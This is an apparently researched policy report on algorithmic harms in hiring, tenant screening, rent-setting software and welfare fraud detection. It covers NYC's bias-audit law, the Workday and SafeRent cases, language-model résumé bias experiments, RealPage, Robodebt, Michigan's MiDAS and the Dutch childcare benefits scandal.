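Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. A published ratio below 0.8 can help someone sue for discrimination, and the damages could exceed the city's fines. *Null Compliance* found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386 entries, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The posted results are therefore probably better than average and can't show whether the law has reduced discrimination.

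### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcement. The New York State Comptroller audited its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

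State auditors tested the complaints system by calling the city's helpline. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that most of the calls never reached the department. Helpline staff told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. A low number of complaints would therefore have been weak evidence that employers were complying, even if applicants had known that software had screened them.

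The state auditors also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed. They found 17 potential violations, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These were possible faults in the quality of audits, the independence of auditors, the data and the way employers posted results, and they don't show that 17 tools discriminated. All 32 companies had already published audits. The worst violations may be among employers that had posted none, which the review didn't cover.

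The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all 17 potential violations or to create a process for finding violations without a complaint. Without such a process, employers that post nothing will probably remain the hardest to check. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these bias audits, expect stricter enforcement.

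### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the state repealed and replaced it, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new Automated Decision-Making Technology Act is narrower and is due to apply from 1 January 2027, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reports in *A view from DC*.

Colorado's Department of Law published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. The department kept the January date but said the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. In Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that this promise isn't binding and asks for at least 12 months after the final rules. It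 also wants a narrower rule on when the state presumes that software has materially influenced a decision. A broad presumption would make it harder for Colorado employers to exempt themselves as New York employers can.

It is uncertain whether enforcement will begin in January. The AI company xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026, and Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is suspended. Zweifel-Keegan still treats 1 January as the deadline in a later article. Either way, the new law can't have affected harm rates yet. The EU's main duties for hiring tools have not begun either.

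### Three legal cases

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that its screening tools discriminated against him and blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). Workday denies that its software discriminates. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its tools, and in 2025 she let age-discrimination claims go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40.

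In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss further claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). The company has also argued that California's civil rights laws don't apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose Workday to the laws of every other state instead. A hearing on whether the case can become a class action is due in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

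None of these rulings finds that Workday's tools discriminated. A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim decides only that the alleged conduct, if it happened, could be illegal. The case may matter most for the records it reveals, since Workday has data on applicants at many employers and outsiders have almost none.

In 2023, the online tutoring company iTutorGroup settled an EEOC case for $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The EEOC alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. According to its complaint, an applicant noticed after reapplying with a later birth date and getting an interview. The alleged rule needed only an applicant's date of birth and sex, though Consumer Reports' *New Research* calls the software AI-powered.

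The federal retreat from disparate impact wouldn't protect an employer that used such a rule, because the rule uses age openly. New York's bias audits would probably miss it, since they don't examine age. The case shows that older laws can apply to crude automated discrimination, but the applicant needed luck or suspicion to discover the discrimination.

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in 2026, is about secrecy more than bias. The plaintiffs argue that the company's applicant scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). That 1970 law lets people see and dispute reports that others use to judge them, and it requires employers to warn applicants before rejecting them because of one. If the plaintiffs win, rejected applicants could get some of the information that rejected borrowers already receive,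 but a win would not show that Eightfold's scores were wrong or discriminatory.

### Experiments with language models

Researchers usually can't inspect a vendor's system, so they test general language models instead, using matched résumés that differ only in signs of race or sex. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 6,006 real American job postings. Each posting had four pairs of candidates. The candidates in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The model had to answer yes or no to offering a phone interview.

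GPT-3.5, released in 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It chose only the white candidate in 953 and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 is a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs, in favour of white names.

None of the later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that training meant to remove bias first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality. But they tested only one model from 2023 and did not vary the training, so this explanation is still a guess.

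Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a gap in the other direction, favoring men, when they had five models estimate salaries from résumés. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Every model gave men higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

The women's and men's résumés differed in descriptive wording as well as in names, titles and pronouns. Women's résumés contained phrases such as "people manager", while men's had phrases such as "technical lead". A smaller test separated the wording from the other cues. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the wording explained the rest. An employer that deleted names from résumés might therefore remove only part of the gap.

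Other experiments also produced conflicting results. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 study by An and colleagues in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés, giving women higher scores and Black men lower ones. They also cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who added realistic details about the employer and found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not remove these gaps.

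Vohra and Ravikiran ran a preregistered replication covering hiring, lending and medical triage. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of their 36 planned comparisons between names remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Switching the model between rating and ranking candidates affected the results about as much as changing the names did.

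The findings conflict partly because a model can invite more women to interview and still suggest lower pay for them. Results also vary with the model, the prompt and the cues. An audit of one product is therefore weak evidence about another, or about the same product after its vendor changes the underlying model.

### Compared with human recruiters

Kline, Rose and Walters provide the best benchmark for these gaps. They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American employers and randomly assigned the names. Employers contacted about 24% of applicants within 30 days, and distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues compare their results with a smaller figure of 1.6 points from the same experiment, which makes GPT-3.5 look worse than employers, but its gap is about equal to the main figure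 of 2.1 points.

| Screener | White minus Black, percentage points | Men minus women, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Large employers (Kline and colleagues) | +2.1 | No significant gap |
| GPT-3.5 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap | No significant gap |

The later rows come from Gao and colleagues. Most models tested had smaller racial gaps than the employers did, usually in the opposite direction, but some had much larger gaps between the sexes. A preference for women or Black applicants can also unfairly deny someone a job, and discrimination law protects people of any race or sex.

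The employers' gap equals 9% of the contact rate for Black names, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.92. This would pass the four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold at 0.8, even though Kline and colleagues concluded with high confidence that 23 of the companies discriminated against Black applicants. A screening tool as biased as the average large employer could therefore pass a New York audit.

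The comparison has other limits. The employers' figures describe whole hiring systems, including any software, while the models judged simplified profiles with no recruiter involved. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) points out that a lost interview means a lost job only if it would have led to an offer. The experiments also can't show how many good workers a tool wrongly rejects, because fictitious candidates never do the job. They therefore measure unequal treatment but not the overall rate of harm.

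Software could still do more harm than an equally biased recruiter if many employers use the same tool. Suppose three recruiters each wrongly reject a fifth of qualified applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. Fewer than 1% of qualified applicants would be rejected by all three. If the three employers instead rely on one model that makes the same mistakes for each of them, 20% would be. Kline and colleagues found that the most discriminatory fifth of companies caused nearly half of the contacts lost to discrimination, so applicants could find fairer treatment elsewhere. They might not be able to if companies shared a tool, though its vendor could correct a fault for every employer at once.

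One result from the benchmark fits the claim that oversight reduces harm. Federal contractors had smaller racial gaps than other companies, and at the time a federal office audited thousands of contractors a year for compliance with employment law. The audits may not be the reason, since contractors also differ from other companies in industry and hiring practices. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind the office's race and sex audits, so researchers could test their effect by repeating the experiment at the same companies and checking whether the gap has widened more among contractors than among other companies.

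## Tenant screening and rent-setting software

Landlords use software to choose among applicants, much as employers do. If a screening report contributed to a refusal, the landlord must name the company that supplied it, and the renter can dispute its contents. The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* want the same right for job applicants. Many large landlords also use software to set rents, which may add a little to the monthly rent of millions of households, whereas a screening error can keep one family from getting a home.

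### How a tenant score is built

A screening company collects an applicant's credit, eviction and criminal records, and often checks their income and employment. GAO's *Rental Housing* (2025), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, lists courthouses, data vendors and other credit-reporting companies among the usual sources. Some tools use machine learning to predict from these records whether the applicant will keep to the lease, and present the prediction as a score or a recommendation.

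The landlord may see only the screening result. Advocacy groups told GAO that landlords can receive a recommendation without the data behind it or the weight given to each item, so neither landlord nor renter can spot a mistake. Upturn, a non-profit that studies technology and civil rights, says landlords also tend to defer to a report's conclusion.

Past rent payments would be among the most relevant evidence about a future tenant, but most scores don't include them. The CFPB cites industry estimates that the credit-reporting system has rental payment history for only 1.7% to 2.3% of American renters. Someone who has paid rent on time for ten years but fell behind on a credit card may therefore get a low score.

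### Records that belong to someone else

Eviction records often include a name but no date of birth, so a screening company has to decide whether the person in the record is the applicant. Suppose 1,000 people in a state share a name and 30 of them have an eviction record. A company that matches on name alone would wrongly link the other 970 to an eviction. If it also required the same date of birth, and birth dates were spread evenly over 50 years, it would wrongly link fewer than two of them on average.

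People with rare names are less likely to be falsely matched to an eviction record. If only ten people share a name and 3% of the population has an eviction record, someone without a record has about a 24% chance of a false match. Banker & Tradesman quotes a CFPB warning that name-only matching is likely to produce more mistakes for Hispanic, Black and Asian people, whose surnames are less varied than those of white Americans.

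A report can also mislead when it is about the right person. GAO describes a 2020 federal suit against the screening company AppFolio over out-of-date eviction and arrest records, some more than seven years old. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused five background-check companies of reporting criminal records that did not exist or were irrelevant, such as traffic violations. All six companies agreed to change their practices.

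### Legal duties without routine checks

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires screening companies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. The Fair Housing Act bans rental discrimination based on race, disability, family status and other characteristics, but courts have disagreed about whether it covers companies that only supply reports. In one case, a disabled Latino man with no criminal conviction could not move in with his mother after her landlord used a CoreLogic screening tool. A trial court rejected the housing discrimination claim against CoreLogic, and an appeal was still pending in June 2025.

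Tenant scores face none of the three checks that define a heavily regulated use. A company can sell a score without having to show any regulator that it predicts unpaid rent, and nobody has to report the score's failures. According to GAO, federal agencies generally have no direct role in monitoring these tools.

The CFPB can sue a screening company, but its routine examinations largely leave out tenant reports. CFPB's *Defining Larger Participants of the Consumer Reporting Market* (2025) explains that the bureau's examination rule for credit-reporting companies excludes information used solely for a decision about a residential lease. The rule therefore lets the bureau examine how a large company handles someone's records for a lender but not for a landlord.

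### Complaints and the TransUnion case

Between January 2019 and September 2022, the CFPB received about 26,700 complaints related to tenant screening. About 17,200 of them, or roughly 4,600 a year, concerned inaccurate information. These counts can't be converted into an error rate without knowing what share of affected renters complain, which nobody knows. If companies sold 10 million reports a year, the error rate would be about 0.5% if one in ten affected renters complained and about 5% if one in a hundred did.

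The second possibility is easy to believe because the CFPB found that many landlords do not consistently send the notices the law requires, so a renter may never learn that a report contributed to a refusal. Some renters who disputed an error saw the same false information in later reports.

Enforcement cases give a better idea of how errors arise. In October 2023 the FTC and the CFPB brought and settled a case against TransUnion and its tenant-screening unit. Multifamily Dive reports that until April 2021 the unit often listed several events in one eviction case as separate evictions. It also misreported outcomes and included sealed records in its reports. A tenant who had won an eviction case could therefore appear to have been evicted several times.

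The FTC puts the settlement at $15 million, which NCLC's *CFPB Also Fines TransUnion $8M for Deception About Delays in Security Freezes* divides into $11 million for consumers and a $4 million penalty. TransUnion told WTOP that it had changed how it reports evictions and expected the changes to become industry standard. The case came two and a half years after April 2021. An examiner could have found the duplicate evictions much sooner by comparing a sample of reports with court files.

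### Louis v. SafeRent

In spring 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, received an email saying a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy of a Massachusetts apartment, according to Fortune (2024). Louis and another applicant sued SafeRent, the company that had scored them. They alleged that its score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and debts unrelated to housing but ignored vouchers. This was a disparate-impact claim, since the score did not use race.

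A voucher changes the landlord's risk because the government pays part of the rent. If the voucher covers $1,400 of a $2,000 rent, the landlord depends on the tenant for only $600. A score that ignores the voucher treats the tenant as responsible for all $2,000.

The Justice Department and the federal housing department argued that the Fair Housing Act covers screening companies. In July 2023 a federal judge allowed the housing claim against SafeRent to proceed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2024) approved a settlement on 20 November 2024 for voucher users whom landlords in the state had rejected because of their SafeRent scores. Cohen Milstein, a law firm for the plaintiffs, reports a settlement of $2.275 million.

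The settlement restricts for five years when SafeRent can include a score, or a recommendation based on one, in its reports. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that landlords requesting a score must certify that the applicant does not currently have a voucher. If SafeRent develops a new score, a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate it. No regulator requires tenant-screening companies to have their scores validated this way. SafeRent admitted no fault, and no court decided whether its score was discriminatory.

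### The same person applying for a mortgage

No authority approves a lender's own credit model, but lenders usually also run mortgage applications through software from the loan guarantors Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. The two companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), examines models at each company three to five times a year, according to GAO's *Property Technology for Homebuying* (2025). FHFA rules also require the companies to validate outside credit scores before accepting them, considering accuracy, reliability, integrity and effects on fair lending.

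| Check | Mortgage applicant | Renter |
|---|---|---|
| Validation of scores before use | Yes, for scores that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accept | No |
| Routine examinations | Yes, of the two companies' models | Largely absent |
| Explanation of a refusal | Specific reasons | Notice that a report contributed |
| Compulsory public reports of failures | No | No |

Tenant screening and mortgage lending form one of the closer matches between a less and a more regulated use of AI. Both draw on credit history and affect where someone can live, and the same person may go through both within a few years. But tenant reports rely more on court records, which are harder to match to the right person than a lender's account records. A higher error rate for renters could therefore come from the records as well as from the lighter rules.

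The available evidence shows that renters have fewer protections against errors, but not that they suffer more of them. An FTC study of ordinary credit reports, published in 2013, found that 5% of consumers had errors that could lead them to pay more for products such as car loans. Neither the CFPB's complaint figures nor GAO's two reviews provide an equivalent figure for tenant reports.

The mortgage checks also have limits. Despite them, Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates on loans that the two companies guarantee. The FHFA has since reduced its oversight of fair lending. In 2025 it withdrew its fair-lending guidance, and officials said it would no longer use dedicated teams for fair-lending examinations.

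### Withdrawn guidance on tenant screening

The CFPB said in 2021 that matching records by name alone violates the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but it withdrew that opinion in May 2025. It also withdrew opinions on sealed or duplicate records and on renters' access to their files. The act did not change, so a renter can still argue in court that name-only matching is not a reasonable procedure.

The status of HUD's main guidance on screening is less clear. In April 2024 the department advised landlords to let applicants dispute negative information, and advised screening companies to disclose everything relevant to a refusal. By February 2025 the guidance was no longer on HUD's public website. HUD told GAO that it had removed the guidance for review, but also that the guidance remained in effect while it updated the website.

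HUD has since published two lists of withdrawn documents. *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (HUD, 2026) names eight, including guidance on online housing advertisements. *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026) lists another 13, including 2016 guidance on criminal records. The tenant-screening guidance is on neither list, so landlords can't easily tell whether HUD still stands by it.

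HUD has also proposed dropping its disparate-impact rule and leaving the doctrine to the courts. EPIC, a digital rights group, objects that screening algorithms can exclude people without discriminatory intent. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision would still allow claims like Louis's, but plaintiffs would have less federal guidance on how to prove them.

### How RealPage pooled landlords' data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords had given it confidential data on their rents and lease terms. According to the complaint, which Common Dreams quotes, RealPage used the data to train and run its software. The department later added several large landlords as defendants.

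Competition normally limits rents because a landlord who charges too much loses tenants to the building next door. If both landlords follow recommendations from the same software, and it uses private data from both, each has less reason to fear that the other will undercut it, even if they never speak to each other. RealPage replied in court that its software lacked influence over the whole market. Landlords can also reject a recommendation, but the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) points out that high rents can persist if doing so is burdensome.

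The alleged harm was higher rents caused by weaker competition, which the software could produce even if it predicted demand perfectly. Testing its accuracy before launch would therefore not have revealed the problem. A regulator would have had to ask whose data the software used and how landlords responded to its recommendations.

### Estimates of the added rent

The Council of Economic Advisers, a group of White House economists, estimated that anticompetitive pricing cost tenants in buildings using the software an average of $70 a month. It put the total for 2023 at $3.8 billion and called this a likely lower bound. The two figures imply that about 4.5 million homes were affected.

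To reach these figures, the economists compared two sets of rents for each metropolitan area. One set assumes that landlords using the same software maximise their combined profits, while the other assumes that each landlord acts alone (Council of Economic Advisers, *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief*, 2024). The difference is the estimated cost of coordination.

The result depends on how readily tenants leave when rents rise, a quantity called the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 5, a 1% rise in rent loses a landlord about 5% of its tenants. In the simplest textbook model, the most profitable rent is

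rent = cost ÷ (1 − 1/elasticity)

If an apartment costs its landlord $1,200 a month and the elasticity is 5 when landlords compete, the rent would be $1,500. A group of landlords acting together faces a lower elasticity, because some tenants who leave one building move to another in the group. At 4.5 the rent would be about $1,543, and at 4 it would be $1,600. A small change in the assumed elasticity more than doubles the added rent, from about $43 to $100.

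The White House estimate also assumes, without testing this, that landlords coordinated, so it is a lower bound on the cost only if they coordinated as fully as the model assumes. RealPage called the report "riddled with flawed assumptions", according to Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Richmond renters* (2025). The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), which opposed a proposed ban in Portland, argues that pricing software can make competitive markets more efficient and that cities should build more homes instead. The White House economists agree that a housing shortage is the root cause of high costs, but the software could still raise them further.

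Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim of the University of Pennsylvania, whose work GAO summarises, found that landlords using pricing software raised rents and accepted more empty apartments when the economy was growing. In downturns, these landlords cut rents and filled more apartments. Areas where more landlords used the software also had higher rents and lower occupancy during growth. These findings show that the software can raise some tenants' rents, but the pattern could come from coordination or from landlords independently reacting faster to demand.

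### A large harm that few people would report

If the White House estimate is roughly right, rent-setting software cost American tenants billions of dollars in one year. A tenant paying an extra $70 a month would rarely report an AI incident, because they can't see what the rent would have been without the software. Even if reporters exposed the scheme, an incident database might record it as a single event. So real estate could be a source of serious harm and still have almost no entries in incident counts.

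The case fits the claim that AI harms concentrate in lightly regulated sectors, since nobody had to approve the software or report its effect on rents. But it can't show that lighter regulation raised the rate of harm, because there is no similar rent-setting product under stricter regulation to compare it with.

### The RealPage settlement and state laws

RealPage and the Justice Department announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents and to stop training its models on data from active leases. Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025) adds that RealPage pays no financial penalty and that its models can't cover areas smaller than a state. This limit makes it harder for the software to model rent changes in a single neighbourhood. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance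 for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025).

MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) describes the May 2026 approval as final in its headline but preliminary in its summary. The court has also approved separate settlements with the landlords Greystar and LivCor.

Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, defended the RealPage deal, saying it was as good as any relief the government would get. A critic quoted by Common Dreams called it a "sham", arguing that landlords could still fix prices using public data. In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, written for landlords, the law firm Taft also expects them to carry on mostly as before.

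New York and California passed their own laws in October 2025. New York's, in force since December 2025, bars landlords from setting rents with software that combines several landlords' data to coordinate prices. It goes further than the federal settlement because it also covers public data. RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025, arguing that it violates free speech. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, applies to every industry and prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade.

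These laws may eventually provide better evidence than the White House model. If pooled data had been raising rents, they should fall in New York buildings that used the software relative to similar buildings there that never used it. The federal settlement makes the test harder because RealPage has to change its software nationwide, so researchers can't treat other states as unaffected.

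## Welfare benefits and fraud detection

A welfare agency can pay, refuse or reclaim a benefit only as the law allows, whereas a private landlord has wide freedom to choose tenants and set rents. People who disagree with the agency's decision can usually appeal to a tribunal, complain to an ombudsman or go to court. In many countries a data protection regulator can also investigate how the agency uses their records.

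Welfare is an awkward test of the claim that AI harms concentrate in lightly regulated sectors, because so much law applies to welfare agencies. Few of them have had to report an algorithm's errors or get outside approval before using it, so by those measures welfare software is lightly regulated. But the agencies behind the worst scandals had more legal duties than almost any employer or lender. It therefore matters which checks existed in each case and why they failed.

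### How Robodebt turned wages into debts

Robodebt, a scheme that Australia began in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits, was simple automation with no machine learning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps. Software divided the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office evenly among the fortnights, then compared this average with the income people had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. If the average was higher, the agency asked them to prove that they had not under-reported. If they could not, it demanded money back.

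Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and earns nothing in the second half. A year has 26 fortnights, so averaging gives an income of A$1,000 in every one. Suppose also that the unemployment benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. (These benefit rules are invented and simpler than the real ones.)

| Per fortnight | First half, in work | Second half, out of work |
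|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit correctly paid | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due according to averaging | None claimed | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

This person correctly reported no income while out of work and received the right benefit. The software would still calculate an overpayment of A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. With the 10% penalty that the scheme could add, the debt would be A$6,435.

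For people who report honestly, averaging creates a debt in fortnights when they earned less than their average but gives them no credit for fortnights when they earned more, so the errors never cancel out. The method is safe only for people with steady incomes, and many people on benefits have irregular ones.

The agency had compared the same records for years, but before Robodebt it treated a mismatch only as a reason to look at someone's file. According to the Royal Commission's overview, republished in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff examined about 20,000 files a year and contacted the person, and if necessary the employer, before deciding whether a debt existed. Robodebt's planners proposed 866,857 reviews covering three financial years and left people to find the evidence themselves. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the agency's website had told them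 to keep them for only six months.

In 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the agency, so it had reason to expect to average most people's incomes. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had reviewed.

### Why tribunal rulings did not stop it

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which sets benefits by a person's actual income each fortnight. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a senior official had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they were preparing the proposal.

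People who challenged their debts often won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases the Administrative Appeals Tribunal was not satisfied that the debt was accurate, because the agency had used averaging, and that in 114 cases it accepted the method. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled five times in 2017 that averaging was unlawful.

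But each ruling applied to only one person's debt. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, recalculated that debt from other evidence and kept averaging everyone else's income. It could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but a decision there would have been public. First-tier hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, so other people with the same complaint could not learn from them.

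The law required officials to give due regard to relevant rulings, but the manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission she had not read a key robodebt ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She said nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

Appeals were also rare. The 545 rulings on averaging amount to about one for every 700 people who later received refunds. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so many people could not have known they had a case.

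The Commonwealth Ombudsman had the power to examine the whole scheme and began investigating in early 2017. Officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then gave a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited the report against critics for the next two years.

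This failed investigation may have done more damage than no investigation, because it officially endorsed the scheme. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) show that about 81% of the scheme's 1.15 million reviews came after the start of 2017.

Two people took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. In November the government conceded the second case and stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income.

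An outside body with the power to refuse approval might have stopped Robodebt at the start, because the legal objection was already on file and the pilots had shown how few people responded. But officials who misled an ombudsman might have misled this body too. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, along with a new duty on officials to help the Ombudsman. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

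### Refunds and compensation

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the wider budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily reports that several people took their own lives while the agency was pursuing them for false debts.

The refund figures show how many people paid money that the government had no lawful basis to demand. This is a different harm from being charged when they owed nothing, and the figures do not give an error rate. The government cancelled any debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and some of the people whose debts it cancelled may have owed something.

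An initial class action settlement distributed about A$112 million in 2022. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants appealed, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out to an average of A$3,800 each. Those who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 for their money.

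### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, a more serious charge than overpayment. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between October 2013 and August 2015. The state later rechecked 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

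The rechecked cases made up only 42% of the 53,633 total, so the overall share of wrong findings could be anywhere from 39%, if every other finding was correct, to 97%, if every other finding was false. The rechecked cases were also not a random sample. The Associated Press (2017) reports that the computer had handled them alone, while staff had played some part in about 28,000 others. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed about half of the cases involving staff and reversed 44% of the findings it reviewed.

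The difference between 93% and 44% suggests that human involvement prevented some errors, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Even 44% is a very high error rate for accusations of fraud.

By August 2017 the state had reviewed more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70% (WKAR (2017)). The review covered people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The right of appeal had therefore not helped tens of thousands of people with good cases, many more than the number of Australians who won rulings against averaging.

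State law made each error more expensive. GovTech reports that Michigan charged penalties of four times the disputed amount, the highest in the country, and collected them by taking wages and tax refunds. Prosecutors also brought criminal charges against 186 people, then dropped them in July 2017. With smaller penalties and no collection before a hearing, the same software would have done much less harm.

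GovTech also found records showing that officials should have known about a data problem more than a year before they stopped relying on the computer alone. The agency would not confirm whether the problem arose when it moved records from a 30-year-old mainframe. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, argued that fully automated fraud findings had broken federal law. If he was right, federal law already prohibited the practice, but nobody enforced it in time.

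The agency kept MiDAS but now requires an employee to verify any finding of fraud. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, used a risk model to help look for fraud. The authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

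In November 2021, the Dutch data protection regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million in a formal penalty decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, the tax authority committed three violations. It kept data on applicants' dual nationality that it should have deleted by January 2014, and it used nationality data to look for organised fraud and to sort applications automatically by risk, although neither task required the data.

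According to Pinsent Masons, the tax authority stopped using nationality in the model in October 2018, three years before the fine. A lawyer at the firm questioned how much a fine can achieve when taxpayers fund it and the money goes back into the state budget.

In April 2022 the regulator imposed a larger fine of €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. According to DutchNews (2022), the list covered more than childcare and other supplementary benefits, so it affected more people. In 2024 the regulator placed the tax authority under increased supervision for five years after reports about another database, according to NL Times' *Data privacy watch dog puts Dutch Tax Authority under increased supervision* (2024). Unlike the fines, the supervision gives the regulator a continuing role.

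The model affected which families the tax authority checked, but the law largely determined how much they lost. Until the highest administrative court changed its position in October 2019, parents who could not show that they had paid their full share of childcare costs could have to repay the entire year's benefit. For example, if childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000, and the parents paid €1,500 of their €2,000 share, this rule would reclaim all €10,000. A proportionate rule would reclaim about €417.

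Removing nationality from the model would have changed which parents faced that demand, but not its size. Under a proportionate rule, a model that used nationality would still have discriminated, but far fewer families would have been ruined. An audit of the model could therefore have found the discrimination and missed the main cause of the debts.

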